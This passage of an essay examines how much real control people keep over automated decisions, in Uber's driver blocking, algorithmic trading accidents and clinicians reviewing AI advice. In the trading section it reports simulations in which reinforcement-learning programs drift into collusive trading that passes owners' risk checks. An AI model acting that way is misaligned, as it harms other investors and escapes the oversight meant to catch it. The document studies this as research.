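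The authority based the amount on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The amount may still be overturned. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

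The fine and the appeal ruling concern different points in a driver's removal. In fraud cases, software could suspend a driver, cutting off their income, before the risk team decided whether to make the suspension permanent. A person could at best reverse the initial suspension after it had taken effect. Uber may see a short suspension as a precaution while staff investigate, but a driver who depends on the app to pay that week's rent has already lost income by the time anyone reviews the case.

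Reviewing an existing block also differs from deciding whether to impose one. The reviewer has to find a reason to let the driver back in, and she may be blamed if he turns out to be a fraudster. If she leaves the block in place, the driver bears the consequences. So even a decent employee may have little reason to look for the software's mistakes.

In draft guidance released for consultation in 2025, the Dutch authority said that human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. Workers also have to know that they can ask for such an assessor. Many do not: PPC Land reports that in a survey by the authority, almost two-fifths of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software decides about them.

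### Where the authority went

In a traditional taxi firm, a dispatcher hands out the rides, and a driver in trouble can argue with the manager. At Uber, the two employees in Kraków had formal authority to deactivate a driver for fraud, but much of the real authority lay with the people who wrote the fraud rules and decided what the reviewers saw and when they had to speak to a driver.

Ratings show the shift more clearly. Suppose a platform removes every driver whose average falls below 4.6 stars, and someone at headquarters raises the minimum to 4.7. That person may remove more drivers in an afternoon than a local manager would in years, without knowing who they are. Nobody has to judge the drivers individually, because the software applies the new minimum to all of them.

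Drivers lost influence as well. They could once explain themselves to someone who knew the local roads and customers and could act on the explanation. Three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case had no such conversation before they lost their accounts. Noble's machine operators could at least turn down a dial when they disagreed with the programmed speed.

The evidence is less clear for line managers in ordinary firms. The managers in the OECD survey reported more autonomy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that software simply takes away their authority. They may have gained control over workers because they can now see more of what their staff do. They may also feel freer because the software handles routine choices, even if it narrows their options in the remaining ones. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Uber is also an extreme case, since it built its business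 around the app and never had to take decisions away from local supervisors.

Still, someone has to choose what an ordinary firm's software measures and how it turns the results into a score. If the firm buys the product ready-made, the vendor may make many of these choices. A manager who disciplines a worker for a low score can then blame the software, while the vendor can reply that the manager made the decision. That would help explain why unclear accountability was the managers' most common concern. Nearly 90% of them said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or worker consultation, but the OECD says more research is needed on how well these measures work.

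Software makes some management decisions without any human review. In March 2021, the District Court held that drivers had not adequately shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly. It reached a different conclusion about Uber's rival Ola, whose software automatically docked drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid. The Court of Appeal went much further in 2023. It also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores on the two platforms as automated decisions, as Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines*.

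The dispute now extends to pay. According to a document from the Dutch judiciary, De Rechtspraak, the foundation WIE International alleges in a class action that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software alone set drivers' pay for each ride and choose which driver is offered the ride. No court has yet upheld these claims. But even a conscientious reviewer could hardly check every fare before the passenger gave up waiting, so a driver who thinks the fares are unfair has to challenge the people who wrote the formula.

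## What do humans still control in automated trading?

A reviewer has even less time to check share prices than taxi fares. High-frequency trading firms now do much of the price quoting on electronic exchanges, and they race each other to react to news. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites measurements from the London Stock Exchange in which these races last microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a light coming on, and longer to read an order.

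Waiting for a person would also cost money. Suppose a firm offers a share at $10.00 and news arrives that makes it worth $10.05. The fastest trader can buy at the old price and gain 5 cents, unless the firm withdraws its offer first. If an employee had to confirm each withdrawal, the firm would lose that race. Aldridge describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm pays for speed because its rivals do, though all would be better off if none did.

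Exchanges could slow trading down. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and clears them together at one price, so traders gain nothing by submitting an order a microsecond earlier. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran such auctions, shortening the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. According to research that Aldridge reviews, the switch made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. So slowing a market down has drawbacks, and even five seconds would not give a person time to check thousands of orders.

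People therefore make decisions that cover many orders at once. A trader might decide to sell $58 million of shares by the end of the day and pick an algorithm to do it. The algorithm then chooses the timing and size of each smaller order. Traders call the original instruction a *parent order* and the smaller ones *child orders*. Other employees set limits on what the software may send, and somebody can shut it down. Three accidents tested these controls.

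### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in well under an hour. A large investor had decided to sell an unusually high number of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Under a rule like that, selling can lead to more selling. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute is 900. If alarmed traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, even if there are no new buyers.

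High-frequency firms and others bought the first futures that were sold. Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares or share funds against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Research cited by Aldridge found that high-frequency firms made the crash worse as willing buyers disappeared, but did not start it.

Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the pause allowed buyers and sellers to come back. Trading reopened at about 1,056.50, and the price climbed to 1,097 within three minutes. One rebound can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, and five seconds is a long time for software that reacts in microseconds. People had decided beforehand what should stop trading and for how long, and no employee chose to stop it at that moment.

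Individual stocks had weaker protection. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them under its own rule, but orders went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent while futures were already recovering, according to another CME Group document. People intervened only afterwards, when Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price.

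A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. The US ones did not trigger on May 6, 2010, because the index did not fall far enough. Within two weeks, staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The SEC was working with exchanges on a pause for any single stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes.

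FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the five-second futures pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Five seconds may be enough for software to post new prices, but a person needs much longer to find out whether a rumour is true.

### Knight Capital

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Their controls must also block orders that appear to be errors because of their price or size, or because they are duplicates. People set the limits and review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies that the controls comply with the rule.

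Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a software update.

Knight's router, the program that splits parent orders and sends out the pieces, still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order it had already traded, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The 2012 update reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on, and a technician mistakenly copied the update to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

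From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of 74 others.

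Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the technology team looked for the fault, the router kept trading. The team removed the update from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

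Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They lacked epistemic access because they did not know what was wrong. Knight had also given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The chief executive's sign-off did not help either. The certificate, signed in March 2012, stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error, which the chief executive did not notice. The reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction. Whoever signs for a whole system of controls depends on other people's checks, much as Dana depends on the summary on her screen.

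### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, an order at Citigroup in London triggered both warnings that a person could dismiss and blocks that nobody on the desk could override. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million respectively. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened to the order almost minute by minute.

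A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. At $7,684.40 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the field that normally showed the value instead showed the quantity multiplied by −1. It read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

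At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. Sixty-five warnings concerned *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned *soft blocks*, which a trader can override. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom and contained no figure because of the missing data. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final window gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

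| Control | Did it need someone's attention? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks | Yes | The trader overrode all of them in one action |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | No | They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Yes | The trader approved $196 billion |
| Entry checks in the trading system | No | They rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Alerts about 284 large orders | Yes | The monitoring desk escalated none of them |
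| Suspensions during trading | No, though staff could lift them | They suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Trader's risk screen | Yes | The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the basket, but let through 42 orders worth $24.6 billion. The selling algorithm happened to limit the damage by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled everything at 9:10. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

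The staff who monitored for such errors missed this one. The staff of the usual monitoring desk were on leave, and the desk covering for them received the 284 alerts within six seconds. As prices fell, the covering staff rang trading desks and read newswires to find out what was moving the market. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

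The trader found the error by accident at 9:07, after opening a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but the screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was still growing. This time the trader had a specific expected figure and an independent one to compare it with. The 711 warnings had provided neither and had required far more reading.

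The automatic limits also depended on people, some of whom had neglected them. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. It would have cancelled the whole London order, but nobody had introduced it there. In March 2020, staff had also raised the price move needed to suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the accident. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added the basket limit, returned the price setting to 5% and cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

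### What each control leaves to a person

People have to think about pre-trade limits when they set or revise them, but not when an order arrives, so the limits are reliable against huge errors but much less reliable against moderate ones. If the trader had typed an extra zero and tried to sell $580 million, New York's $4 billion limit would not have blocked the basket. Lower limits would catch more errors but also block more genuine orders, so somebody has to decide how many wrongly blocked orders the firm can tolerate.

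Humans have control even earlier, when they test the algorithms. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms to do this, and UK rules contain a similar duty. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow trades across them. Part of the trouble at Knight also arose between systems, because one part of its software had registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

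MiFID II also requires a *kill switch*, a way for a firm to cancel its outstanding orders at once. A manual kill switch leaves the most to a person, who has to notice the problem and be sure enough of it to stop the firm's business. It can't reverse completed trades. If Knight's staff had stopped the router after ten minutes, the firm would already have made almost 900,000 unwanted trades at the incident's average rate. Software can operate the switch instead. Knight had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but it had nothing similar for the router.

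Circuit breakers work even if nobody at the trading firms is paying attention, because the exchange applies them. But they trigger only after prices have moved, and a halt on one exchange can send orders to another, as it did in the Flash Crash.

### Algorithms that learn their own strategy

Knight's router and Citigroup's selling algorithm followed rules that people had written. With *reinforcement learning*, a person sets the goal, and the software finds a strategy by trying out actions and learning to favour those that brought the highest rewards. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that leading hedge funds are increasingly using AI to trade and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

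They simulated a market to test whether such programs would compete with each other. In each round, a few traders learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Trading heavily can bring a trader more profit in that round, but it moves the price closer to the asset's true value and leaves less profit for the others. A cartel would therefore agree to trade cautiously, but the programs had no way to make agreements. Each program received past prices and values, the current value and its own profits, but no information about whom it was trading against.

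Each program used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit from this round + discounted value of the next situation),

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest result gets. The program acts at random much of the time at first. Later it almost always takes the action with the highest *Q*.

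In a wide range of settings, the programs ended up trading cautiously and earning higher profits than they would have under competition. When prices clearly showed how the others had traded, the programs traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. This works like a cartel's punishment for members who break its agreement, although nobody had programmed it.

When random trading by others obscured that information, the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that an aggressive order earns 20 on a lucky day and 0 on an unlucky one, for an average of 10, while a cautious order always earns 8. Suppose also that *α* is 0.5 and future rounds don't count. A program with the correct estimate of 10 lowers it to 5 after one unlucky day and switches to cautious orders. Once it has stopped experimenting, it places no more aggressive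 orders that could correct the estimate. After a lucky day the estimate rises to 15, but the program keeps placing aggressive orders, so later results correct it. If all the programs stop trading aggressively because of this flaw, they all earn more at other investors' expense. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Other simulations had mixed results. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, found that learning agents sometimes kept profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), by contrast, one agent in a zero-sum contest took business from its rival and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading cheaper for investors. Whether learning algorithms collude may depend on the goals people give them. None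 of these experiments took place in a real market, where firms replace their software and new competitors arrive.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. He is right about the word's ordinary meaning, and Dou and colleagues note that competition law also looks for communication or shared intent. But other investors lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called, and they may have nobody to hold responsible.

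By setting limits in advance, people still decide how much a learning program may risk. These limits can also provide much of the benefit of a good strategy. Aldridge describes an experiment in which simulated traders bid at random but could not make loss-making trades. The market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders, whereas random traders without that restriction did much worse. Aldridge concludes that market rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies.

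However, people who set risk limits aren't deciding whether the program competes. A colluding program trades less than a competitive one, so it would pass every check on order size. It also makes money, so a loss limit would not shut it down. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the program tracks its owner's wish for profit but not the public's reasons for wanting competition. The owner may not know that the program has stopped competing.

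An exchange or regulator is better placed to notice, because it can compare many firms' orders and look for programs that all start trading aggressively after a large price move. The learning flaw would be harder to find because it produces no such punishments. Making prices less informative wouldn't solve the problem either, because the flaw took over when prices were less informative.

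## Do clinicians catch the machine's mistakes?

Clinicians should be better placed than traders to catch a machine's mistakes. They usually have minutes rather than microseconds, and they have trained for years to make the same judgements themselves. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says their role is changing from decision-maker to reviewer. Software flags a possible lung cancer or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician becomes the "final filter". AHRQ adds that people are not always consistent or effective reviewers.

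A clinician checking a machine's advice can fail by accepting wrong advice or by ignoring right advice. Hospitals had the second problem long before modern AI.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

If a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the hospital's software shows a warning, and she has to change the order or override the warning. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Those figures come from older research, but *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found a similar rate at one hospital, where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

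Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that the alert may repeat an earlier one or concern an exception the doctor already knows about. At one large academic medical centre in the 2025 review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. An override rate of 92% there could have come from perfect judgement or from random clicking, as with Dana's approval rate.

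Frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). One medical centre withdrew its alert system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new alerts more readily.

Selective alerts have done better elsewhere too. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode only 37% of the 2,361 alerts, though the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) reports that physicians overrode between 22% and 29% of alerts, depending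 on the type of visit, in a Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts. High override rates are therefore not universal, and where they occur, they may be due as much to the alerts as to the doctors.

Clinicians also find it hard to tell how good an alert system is, because they see one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor on the ward might well have noticed the false alarms, but would have had much more trouble noticing the missed cases, because no alert appeared.

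### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments with AI advice have mostly studied the opposite failure, in which clinicians follow the machine when they shouldn't. In the best-known one, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

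Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The share of wrong suggestions they caught could be higher than 19.8% and 45.5%, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one. Even so, very experienced radiologists may have missed around half of the errors.

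Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals because nobody's health depended on the readings and the fake AI was wrong far more often than products in clinical use. Other research does not consistently find that experience protects people. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found mixed results in the ten studies that compared how experts and non-experts acted on AI advice.

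Clinicians who rarely catch an AI's mistakes can still be more accurate overall with its advice than without it, provided that it makes few mistakes. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would choose the correct category 70% of the time without help. If she responded to suggestions as Dratsch's inexperienced readers did, an AI that was right 95% of the time would raise her accuracy to about 77%. An AI that was right 70% of the time, as in the 40 test cases, would lower it to about 62%. Her accuracy would stay at 70% with an AI that was right about 84% of the time.

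Training might help clinicians catch these mistakes. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

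The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, and the adjusted difference is 14. Both differences are averages over all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw difference on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since all the physicians had taken it. It also had no group working without AI.

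Without such a group, it is hard to know how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allows an estimate. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they had not.

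So a large part of the apparent obedience was doctors and software finding the same cases misleading. The remaining 17 points could be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall the doctors did better with the assistant: the share of consultations in which their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.)

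### Learning from patients that the machine is wrong

Doctors who miss a software error at first might still notice over time that their patients' results don't match what the software told them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

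The classification had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
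|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, following the AI's labels made them look accurate to anyone who simply counted recoveries. The physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. She also needed some untreated patients to judge the drug itself, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

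This can't explain the second experiment, in which the expected recovery rate was 70% in both groups whatever the physicians did. They still thought the drug worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories and normally work with tested classifications. But their ratings of the drug are harder to defend on those grounds, because by then they had seen 60 results.

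### Would wrong advice from a person do the same harm?

In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. On this view, a physician who got the same bad hints from a senior colleague or a textbook would also have scored lower, and the effect the trial found isn't specific to AI. The trial can't rule this out, because no participant received the planted errors from a human.

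Separating the two explanations would take at least three groups of physicians working on the same cases. One would get no advice, one wrong advice labelled as an AI's, and one the same wrong advice labelled as a human expert's. If the second group did worse than the third, physicians would be deferring more to the machine than to a human expert. If both did worse than the first group by the same amount, Zwaan and colleagues would be right.

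The evidence tends to support their view. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based. The label may matter more when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians rated correct advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, and they were most accurate when that advice came with marks on the image.

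If Zwaan and colleagues are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened in the trial, and teaching doctors to be suspicious of AI in particular would not address the cause. But sign-off would be no better a safeguard, because doctors still missed errors that hospitals rely on them to catch, whatever the reason. Software can also repeat one mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas a confused colleague misleads only the people he talks to.

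### Breast screening with fewer readers

The MASAI trial in Sweden is strong evidence that clinicians and AI can do well together. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening or AI-supported screening, in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). About 90% of mammograms in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, Lund University says.

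With AI, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Screening can pick up tumours that would never have caused trouble while missing dangerous ones, so the final results, published in January 2026, covered *interval cancers*, which come to light between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the new process was no worse. It detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless tumours the programme found.

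MASAI compared whole screening programmes, so we can't tell from these results how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A much smaller study that Sánchez reviews gives some reason to worry. Ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The researchers had chosen the examinations to include many AI errors. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This is compatible with MASAI's results, because if the software misses few cancers, a programme can find more cancers in total even if its radiologists become worse at finding those few.

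The radiologists in MASAI had the final say on the scans they read, but the software's score determined whether one or two of them read each scan. A cancer with a score of 9 had one reader, and a cancer with a score of 10 had two. Scores can change when the software is updated. An older version of one screening model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Whoever picks the version and the cut-off therefore decides which women get a second reader, an authority that radiologists don't have when they read an individual scan.

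### A second check in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, software reviews the clinician's work. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and often has no specialist to ask. While the officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews them in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal. They have to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing, but they still decide what to do. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR that she thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow signal prompted her to check his heart (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026). She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

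Penda had to address dismissed alerts before the tool was much use. Officers had to request advice from the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tested alerts that came as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, officers had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Red alerts about incomplete medical histories were so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes and a first study of 39,849 visits. Its authors worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. In the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they were learning from the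 tool, whereas one study of colonoscopy found a loss of skill.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Six independent Kenyan family physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool, with adjusted odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the physicians were grading written notes, which the tool comments on, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

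The trial did not show that patients benefited. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care, in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible and might be worth having at four cents per patient.

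Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel to judge whether the advice in 1,000 red alerts was right, which the old override statistics did not show. The panel considered 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Many of these must have been cases in which the officers followed only part of the advice, since they ignored it altogether in only 23.2%.

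The main problem in these clinics, then, was that people did too little with good advice. The panel thought the advice was at all unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of the 1,000 alerts, so the trial gives little idea of how often the officers would catch bad advice.

### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

Clinical officers in Nairobi see perhaps five or six patients an hour. Doctors who work for health insurers may handle far more cases, and they never meet the patients. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At Dana's pace of two minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 10,000 hours.

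Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler than the AI in the medical trials. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

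Without the file, a doctor could not catch the list's mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the records and overturned the refusal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

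The people who maintained the list held the real authority over these claims. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage, which the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. Doctors later signed those denials, giving the formal approval that the rules required.

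Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them, though patients may have to pay for it. In court, Cigna said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Cigna (2025) also denied in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm".

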